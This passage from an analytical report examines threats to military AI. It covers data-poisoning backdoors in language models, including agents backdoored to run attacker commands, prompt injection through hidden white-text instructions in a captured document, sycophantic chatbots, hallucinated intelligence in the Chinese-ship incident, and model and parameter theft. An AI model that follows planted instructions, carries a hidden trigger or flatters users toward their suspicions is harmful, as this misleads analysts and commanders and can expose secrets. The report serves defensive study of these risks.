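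Secret pictures are harder to reach, but an enemy still has some control over what they show. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, relays a scenario from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an army changes how its vehicles look to mislead a model trained on pictures of them. For example, it could paint one mark on all its trucks for a year and then paint the same mark on its launchers. This resembles the antivirus trick in Lohn's primer, and every label in the collection would be correct. But the enemy would have to guess which pictures the other side trains on, and an analyst might notice the mark.

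Poisoning at the storage or training stage takes an insider or a break-in, so ordinary computer security is the main protection there.

### A worse model or a hidden trigger

Some attackers poison data to make a model worse at everything. A simple way is to swap labels, for example by labeling trucks as launchers and launchers as trucks. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, contrasts this with a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact and changes the output only when a trigger is present, such as a mark on a roof or a particular word in a document.

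Testers will probably notice general damage because accuracy falls, but they can easily miss a backdoor. If q is the share of test cases that contain the trigger,

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with it

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on ordinary pictures and always wrong when the trigger is present. It scores 95% on a test set without the trigger, the same as a clean model, and 94.99% if one test picture in 10,000 contains it.

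General damage also seems to require more poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured it in language models through perplexity, which is

P = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The damage is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

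Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where ε is the share of the training text that is poisoned. Δ grew roughly as a power of ε. An attacker who faces a collection ten times as large therefore needs about ten times as much poison to keep the same share.

### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, most researchers assumed that backdoors also needed a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

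The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, according to Anthropic's account) and then a run of random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

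The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any of them with 100. After the trigger, perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes text noticeably worse. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest model learned from. They were enough even though that model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

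A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the planted rule. If a model has confused trucks with launchers, however, training on clean text about them keeps correcting the mistake. The researchers also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably far larger, so the study does not support ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". The team chose gibberish, a harmless output, because they could measure it without further training. In a second test, a backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not check whether either backdoor would survive the safety training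 that commercial developers add. They also tested only language models, so 250 is not an estimate of how many doctored pictures would corrupt a vehicle detector.

The study did test one harmful behaviour, in fine-tuning, when developers train a model on a smaller set of chosen examples after the first round of training. The team poisoned that set so that the model would answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would need access to the developer's fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply this data and that an adversary might infiltrate them, but add that few people have studied how practical this is.

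### From a web page into the training data

The 250-document experiment started with the poisoned documents already in the collection. Anthropic argues that getting them there is the attacker's main difficulty, and that the finding therefore helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic develops language models itself, but its argument is reasonable, because an attacker who could guarantee that a single page would be included could make that page longer.

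Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in website comments would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted test comments into saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of what was left, so

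0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try to poison about 190,000. Graf and colleagues put the number between 100,000 and 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

That range is uncertain in both directions. Most of the failures are pages with no comment section, which an attacker could skip. But live sites also moderate comments, and the filters came from one developer's published process. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one Souly's team used, but about two-thirds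 of planted false claims survived.

An attacker could poison more training data with less effort through Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That share is more than a thousand times larger than the 250 documents' share of the largest model's training data.

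### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the effects of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the gap fell to 2.6 points. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training. Hubinger's team inserted those backdoors after the first round of training, so their result doesn't settle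 whether the effects of poisoned web text would also persist.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful backdoor in models during the first round of training, then put them through three more stages on clean data. The finished models were agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran that command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary phrase in the request itself, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string planted in other material. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

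In these figures, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, a model that ran the command 8% of the time would run it at least once in 93% of sets of 32 attempts (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). That is a fair way to count when many people use an agent every day, but the risk from a single use would be much lower than these figures.

The strong result also needed about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The two studies together therefore do not show that 250 web pages can make a commercial agent run harmful commands.

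Larger models lost more of their planted bias in Graf and colleagues' tests but kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' tests. The difference may arise because a bias affects every answer on its subject, so many fine-tuning examples can correct it, whereas clean examples never trigger a backdoor. Neither team tested that explanation, and both used models far smaller than the commercial ones on GenAI.mil.

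### Models and datasets from other people

Few agencies train a large model from scratch. They usually buy or download one and fine-tune it, so they also take on the effects of whatever its developer's data contained. Fine-tuning works like the first round of training, but it lowers the loss only on the new examples. If none of them contains the trigger, the loss doesn't penalise the hidden behaviour, and the model isn't trained to unlearn it. The behaviour may still fade by accident, because fine-tuning can change parameters that it shares with other tasks.

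Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that an attacker can corrupt the data an image model learns from. They planted a backdoor in a model that recognised American road signs and then retrained it on Swedish ones. Accuracy still fell by an average of 25% when the backdoor's trigger was present.

Agencies can at least check that they received the model file the developer released. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and signs it with a secret key. The agency computes the hash again and verifies the signature with the matching public key. This catches changes made after signing, unless someone has stolen the secret key. But if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid.

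Provenance records have a similar limit. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised organisations to verify where data comes from as they collect it, according to ExecutiveGov. A good record helps engineers find and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. But even if it shows that a passage came from Wikipedia on a certain date, the person who edited the page may have been dishonest. For collections made up of web addresses, a stored hash of each picture would reveal whether an address's new owner had swapped the picture, but engineers would still need another way to check that the original was sound.

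The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic came out of a dispute over limits the company wanted to keep on the government's use of its models, and was not a finding of tampering. The label allows the government to bar contractors from using those models. In August a California judge ruled that one version of it was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. The defence secretary had made no finding of malice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could update it, which is true of most model suppliers. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear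 the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

### False material that a model looks up

Many chatbots search for information before they answer. Software takes the user's question, searches the web or a store of documents, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer based on them. False material only has to rank high in that search. It does not have to survive filtering or training, and it can affect a model whose training ended long ago. But the effect stops once someone removes the page, and users can trace the claim if the system lists its sources. (A page that gives the model hidden instructions is a different attack, prompt injection.)

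The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing the network's sites.

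Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They attributed these references mainly to a lack of reliable sources on obscure subjects, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

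The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard based its questions on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards them. Neither figure measures how likely an ordinary question is to bring up propaganda. A link to a Pravda site is weak evidence that anyone poisoned the model's training, because the chatbot may have found the page by searching the web while answering. The danger is greatest for subjects on which little else has been published, such as a minor official or a village near the front, and intelligence analysts often ask about such subjects.

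### What the INSS memorandum shows about military systems

The Pravda network is one of four cases in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv. INSS dated it April 2026 and posted it in July, and Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the research. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical, that it can affect intelligence assessments, targeting and the processing of surveillance data, and that an enemy could plant a backdoor that stays inactive until a crisis.

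All four cases are civilian. In 2016 members of the public quickly changed the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. A 2018 study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model used for warfarin, a blood thinner. In 2023 researchers showed weaknesses in Wikipedia and in LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions. The fourth case, the Pravda network, is the only one that resembles a state campaign.

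These cases are good evidence that outsiders can reach public data and that this may harm models trained on it. They don't show that an enemy has reached the data behind a targeting model, so the military effects are hypothetical. Dormant backdoors have more support, because Souly's and Hu's teams both built models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared, though only in a laboratory. A government might keep a successful attack on its own systems secret, so the lack of a public military case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

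Hershkovitz advises the people who run these systems to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan for outputs they can't fully trust. This is sensible even if no poisoning occurs, because the same plans would help with ordinary errors.

### Why secret systems inherit the problem

A classified network keeps outsiders off its computers, but much of the material on it came from public sources. Commercial language models, for example, learned from the open web before they were installed on such networks. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which gives armed forces a reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and open sources. It also reports that US forces almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system that drew on signals intelligence and open sources led analysts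 to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone planted false data, but an enemy who poisoned the data would want to cause the same kind of error.

Mixing sources makes it harder to tell how many are independent. Suppose analysts put the chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. They receive three reports, each five times as likely to appear if the suspicion is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5 to 99, and the chance rises to 56%. If all three copy the same article, they count as one report, and the chance is only about 5%. A network of websites that repeat each other's stories can therefore make a weak claim look well supported, even if no one has tampered with secret files.

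The claim may also become separated from its source. If a model summarises a web page and an analyst files the summary in a classified database, another model may later retrieve it as internal reporting. Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, so people can't trace every claim by hand. The software has to record each claim's source and pass that source on with every summary.

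## Can an outsider steer a language model that analysts rely on?

A document that an analyst's chatbot reads can contain instructions as well as false claims. If the model follows those instructions as though the analyst had typed them, whoever wrote the document gains some control over the answer. This is called prompt injection, and the UK's cyber security agency doubts that it can ever be fully fixed.

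Armed forces already depend on language models. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, in the war with Iran, Anthropic's Claude and similar tools sifted data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources to flag potential targets for commanders. Some of the material these tools read comes from the enemy or from places where an enemy can publish.

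### Why the model can't separate orders from evidence

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases, SQL injection, which does have a complete fix. Many websites look up records by inserting whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language. In simplified form, the command might be

find records where name = '[typed text]'

A visitor who types Smith gets Smith's records. But a visitor who types Smith' or 'a' = 'a changes the command to

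find records where name = 'Smith' or 'a' = 'a'

The visitor's quotation mark closes the name early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', every record meets the condition and the database returns them all.

The fix is a parameterised query. The website first sends the database the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The typed text then fills the blank, and the database treats it only as a value to look for. If an attacker types a command there, the database searches for a person with that text as their name.

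A language model has no such blank. The software joins the agency's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the document into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

p( xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ; θ )

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far and the model's parameters θ. Nothing in this expression records who wrote which token. The analyst's request influences the output through the same calculation as a sentence on page 40 of the document.

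Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark where a document begins and ends. Both measures help, but training only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, and the marks are just more tokens. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post on the centre's blog, that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable", and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and to distrust any product that claims to stop them. If a system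 can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

His claim is about current models, so it leaves open whether a future model could keep instructions and data apart. But he also gives a reason not to wait for one. SQL injection became most common around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and although programmers knew how to remove the flaw, it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer habits made it rare.

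### A captured document

Suppose soldiers capture a laptop with 200 pages of supply records, and an agency uses a language model to summarise what the enemy has stored and where. Most of the pages show fuel arriving at a depot by a river. One page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any program summarising the records to describe the depot as empty and leave out the deliveries.

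The software extracts the text of every page, including the white letters, and combines it with the agency's instruction to the model. If the model follows the planted sentence, the summary says that the depot is empty. The analyst, who had no time to read 200 pages, relies on the summary and reports that the enemy has abandoned the river route. A planner reads the report and moves a drone that was watching the depot. Neither the analyst nor the planner has seen the planted sentence, and the enemy never accessed the agency's network.

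An enemy could also plant false content of the kind the Pravda network spreads, such as a page claiming that the depot is empty. But the other pages would still show fuel arriving, and a good summary would mention the contradiction. A planted instruction can be more powerful because it may change how the model treats everything else it has been given, so one page could make it leave out the evidence in the other 199.

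The hidden instruction is also easier to expose than a convincing false record, because the true records are still there. An analyst who opens a few of the pages will see the deliveries listed. The white text, if found, is strong evidence of an attack, whereas a false supply record might be an honest mistake.

The enemy in this example doesn't know which model the agency uses, what standing instructions the model has, or whether anyone will put the laptop's contents through a model at all. It also never sees the summary, so it can't correct a failed attempt. This is a serious obstacle, but a former senior US official quoted by Hindustan Times described the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones. If that is right, an enemy could test its attack on the commercial version and reuse whatever worked.

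### What a success rate depends on

David C argues from how the models work and gives no success rates. An agency that wants a rate for its own system has to measure it, and the result will depend heavily on how many tries the testers allow, as it did with Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Fifty attempts with the same wording may all fail, so an attacker would vary it.

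Testing the model without the filters and permissions around it may make the whole system look weaker than it is. A test that replays a fixed list of old attacks may overstate the system's security, because a real opponent would look for wording that gets past those safeguards.

Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and recommends logging enough to spot the failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, alerts the defenders with probability d, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that a success comes before the first alert is

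p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of fooling the model and a 2% chance of getting the attacker caught, the attacker succeeds before being caught half the time. If defenders raise the chance of catching the attacker to 18%, the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time, even though the model is just as easy to fool. An agency learns very little about either probability by trying one planted sentence on its chatbot and seeing it fail, so that test can't show that the system is safe.

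### When the model can act

In the depot example, the planted sentence could only change a summary, and a person still had to read it and make a decision. The danger grows when the software lets the model use tools, other programs it can start by writing a command. The agents that Pentagon staff have built on GenAI.mil are broadly of this kind.

| What the software lets the model do | What a planted instruction could cause | Who could catch it |
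|---|---|---|
| Summarise a document for one analyst | A false or incomplete summary | The analyst, by opening the document |
| Search secret files to answer a question | An answer that leaves out the most relevant files | The analyst, by running a separate search |
| Save reports in a shared database | A false entry that later searches bring up | Anyone who traces the entry to its source |
| Send messages or run programs | Secret files sent to the wrong people, or records deleted | Possibly nobody, if the software acts before a person looks |

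David C's rule is to judge the last case by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a long-established computer security term for a program that has more authority than the attacker and can be tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. The depot instruction could only mislead analysts, but an attacker might use the same white text to tell an agent that can send email to send every file that mentions the river.

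A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, which makes it harder to get a stolen file out. This isolation does much less to prevent a false database entry or a misleading message to a colleague, because neither has to leave the network.

David C recommends a safeguard that came from a discussion between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. This rule fits intelligence work badly. The enemy wrote the captured documents, so under this rule a model that reads them should have no access to secret files, yet analysts want these tools largely to compare enemy documents with secret ones. The section after next covers designs that limit permissions in this way.

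### The Chinese ship

A chatbot's wrong answer can affect military decisions even when no attacker is involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how one such answer nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

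The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders believed it was accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that military aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials only then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

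The story rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets retold the story within days, but their versions don't confirm it because they relied on the same four sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check one source's description of the report as "entirely false". It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It may or may not have been GenAI.mil, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

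The accounts also disagree about who brought the secret and public material together. Schuler and most others write that the chatbot did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed both into it. If the chatbot searches for its own material, an instruction that an attacker plants in any document it can reach might end up in the model's input, whereas an attacker has to get the document past the analyst first if the analyst chooses the material.

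### How a guess became intelligence

The chatbot's error was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces in the same fluent style as a true one. US intelligence agencies knew about this weakness long before the ship incident. According to the headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024), they think people should treat the technology like a "crazy, drunk friend".

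Few commanders would launch aircraft on the basis of a chatbot's answer. But by the time the claim reached them, it was in a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, yet it probably did more than the first to make people believe the claim, because readers could no longer see that it came from a chatbot.

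The analyst did not check the answer, despite being the only person who certainly knew that a chatbot had produced it. One possible reason is pressure, as some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has led to analysts being pushed to produce and share reports faster. Several sources also thought that younger analysts in particular are likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. These are the opinions of unnamed officials, some of them older staff talking about younger colleagues, who gave no figures.

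Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a study from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The article also describes a Princeton paper on sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with the user. Talking to one had much the same effect as being given evidence for what the user already believed, making people more confident but no closer to the truth.

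As the article describes them, both findings are about chatbot users in general, whereas analysts are trained to weigh sources. Sycophancy could still be a particular problem in intelligence work, because analysts often begin with a suspicion. Someone who asks whether a cargo could be nuclear components has already suggested an answer. Nobody has reported how the analyst worded the question about the ship.

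A person can also trust a tool too much for sensible reasons. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 times in 100 and checking an answer against its sources takes ten minutes. An analyst who checks everything will spend nearly 17 hours, on average, to find each mistake. Under pressure to work faster, most people would start to skip the check. The temptation grows as the tool improves, but an attacker needs only one false answer on an important subject to be believed.

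### Where a planted falsehood would have been caught

The ship case is a rough test of how well the people who read a chatbot's output would stop a deliberate falsehood, because a falsehood would have to get past the same readers as the error did.

The analyst missed an accidental error, and a planted one would be harder to spot because whoever planted it would make it fit what the analyst expected to find. The formatting step would not have helped either, since the AI was only rearranging text it had been given. Commanders who received the finished report took it as accurate, and nothing in its format gave them reason to doubt it.

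Adding more reviewers who saw only the finished report would have made little difference. Such reviewers are no more independent of each other than three reports copied from the same article. If the finished report contains no sign of the error, they will all miss it.

In the spring, officials found the problem by comparing the report with the underlying intelligence. Whether that check would have stopped an attack depends on the type of attack. If someone had hidden an instruction in a web page that made the model call the cargo nuclear components, the manifest and the intercepted signals would still not have supported the claim, and officials who compared the report with them would probably have noticed. If someone had falsified the manifest itself, it would have agreed with the report, and officials would have needed a separate source, such as a port inspection, to discover that it was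 false.

Checking the original sources is therefore a much better defence against prompt injection than against false content. But the check came very late, and Schuler does not say what prompted it. A routine check before any boarding might well catch the next error, but one that depends on an official happening to have doubts might not. CNN reports that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

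It is also not known how often such errors get through. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general (the government's internal watchdogs) to have unrestricted access to examine the ship case and a US strike on Minab in Iran, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also want the inspectors to find out whether AI-enabled targeting has had other serious failures the public hasn't heard about. Gulf News notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

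The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that no intelligence report is sent out with an AI-generated error. No agency could promise that, any more than it could promise reports free of human error. Requiring agencies to label the claims in each report that came from a model would be more practical, because a commander could then have someone check the claim about the cargo before the aircraft took off.

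## Can secrets be drawn out of a model?

A model's answers depend on its parameters, and its parameters depend on its training data, so the answers reveal a little about both. Someone who collects enough answers may be able to copy the model, tell whether a particular document was in its training data, or recover part of that document. Someone who steals the parameters can attempt the same things in private. These attacks would be more serious if the Pentagon went ahead with a plan to let companies train models on classified data. So far, models have processed classified data but have not been trained on it.

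### Copying a model through its answers

To copy a model f, an attacker sends it many inputs x, keeps the answers, and trains a new model g to reproduce them. Training looks for the parameters φ that minimise the average of

L( g(x; φ), f(x) )

so f's answers do the job that human labels do in ordinary training. Developers call this distillation, and they also use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models.

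Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, who used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 exchanges each. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). China rejects the charge, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The figures come from a competitor and a rival government, and they measure how much the firms copied but don't show how closely the copies match the originals.

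A foreign intelligence service could use a copy of a model to practice attacks on the original. It could refine a prompt injection without leaving failed attempts in the victim's logs. If the copy were of an image model, the service could use it to prepare evasion attacks.

Attackers may also benefit from copying search software. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can find the documents closest in meaning to a question. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers trained cheap and accurate imitations of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. They noted that an attacker could use an imitation to write passages that rank highly in searches that use the original. An enemy could use this method to push a false document to the top of an analyst's search results.

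All of this requires the ability to query the model. A model on an isolated network is much harder to copy, unless it is nearly the same as one sold to the public.

### Was this document in the training data?

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the model usually predicts them better than similar text it was not trained on. A membership inference attack uses this difference to infer whether a document was in the training data. The attacker might compare the document's perplexity under the target model with its perplexity under a similar model that was not trained on it. If a cable has a perplexity of 3 under the target and 20 under the other model, the target was probably trained on it.

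A foreign service could try this on its own secret cables. A positive result would suggest that the other side had obtained a cable. If each official had received slightly different wording, the service might also learn whose copy leaked.

The test often fails on models trained on huge collections. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues found that such attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning probably leaves a clearer trace, because developers often train on a small set of documents several times. *AdapterSwap* (2024) describes add-on modules, small sets of extra parameters that each learn from one category of documents. A Llama-2 model had a perplexity of 2.4 on a category's documents with the matching module and 15.2 without it. This compares whole categories,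 so it shows how large the signal can be but not how well anyone could identify a single document.

A positive result is also weak evidence if the attacker tests documents at random. Suppose the test flags 90% of the documents that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not. If one in 1,000 of the tested documents was in the training data, a flagged document has less than a 2% chance of having been in it. If the attacker already thought a document had a 50% chance of being in the data, a flag would raise that to about 95%.

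### Recovering the text itself

An attacker can also try to make a model reproduce its training data, either by giving it the start of a passage to continue or by generating a lot of text and keeping the passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the second method on GPT-2, an early language model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They checked 1,800 candidate passages and found that 604 were in the training data. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one document each.

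GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, and its developer could help check the results. A spy who extracted an agent's name from a secret model would not know at first whether it was real or a hallucination. But a short list of possible names would be useful to an intelligence service that could put each person under surveillance.

Larger models tend to memorise more, according to research cited by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025). They add that a model can disclose a secret in its own words during ordinary use, even if it hasn't memorised any sentence. A filter that searches for exact passages would miss this.

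### Stealing the parameters

An attacker can sometimes steal a small share of a language model's parameters exactly by querying it. The model's last step multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a table of parameters to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but the scores can vary in only d independent ways. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can therefore work out d and, apart from a choice of coordinates, the table.

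In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole table of final-layer weights from two small OpenAI models for under $20. They found that the table's width, d, was 1,024 in one model and 2,048 in the other. They estimated that recovering the table from the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. Their method does not recover a model's other layers.

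An attacker who wants to copy the whole model needs a break-in, a dishonest insider or captured hardware. A model with 13 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card and would take about 35 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. A model with a trillion parameters would take nearly two days at that speed, giving defenders more time to notice.

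An attacker who steals a model moves from black-box to white-box access, and can then compute gradients, retrain the model to drop its refusals, and run unlimited membership tests without leaving logs. Someone who captures a drone can learn from even simple tests, such as showing its model pictures of their own vehicles to see which ones it recognises.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would happen in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models first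 on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

*CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a commercial AI cloud that will run inside secure data centres for US intelligence and defence. It is not clear whether training on classified data has begun. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early use of models tuned for the military, but did not report what data they were tuned on.

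There is a good case for the plan, because a model trained on years of surveillance reports would have learned the abbreviations and a unit's usual movements, and it might reveal a connection that no analyst would think to search for. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026): "Feed it enough, it knows too much."

The reported safeguards are mostly meant to keep outsiders and company staff away from the data. They would not stop the finished model from revealing secrets to users whose clearances don't cover them. Training on classified documents would also make theft of the model more damaging. A model that only reads such documents while answering doesn't store them in its parameters, so a thief would get little more than a commercial model. A model trained on them would need the same protection as the most secret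 document in its training data.

### Why one model can't keep compartments apart

Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and analysts see only the ones they need for their jobs. Training a model on several compartments adjusts the same set of parameters for all of them, and those parameters don't record which compartment a fact came from or who is allowed to know it.

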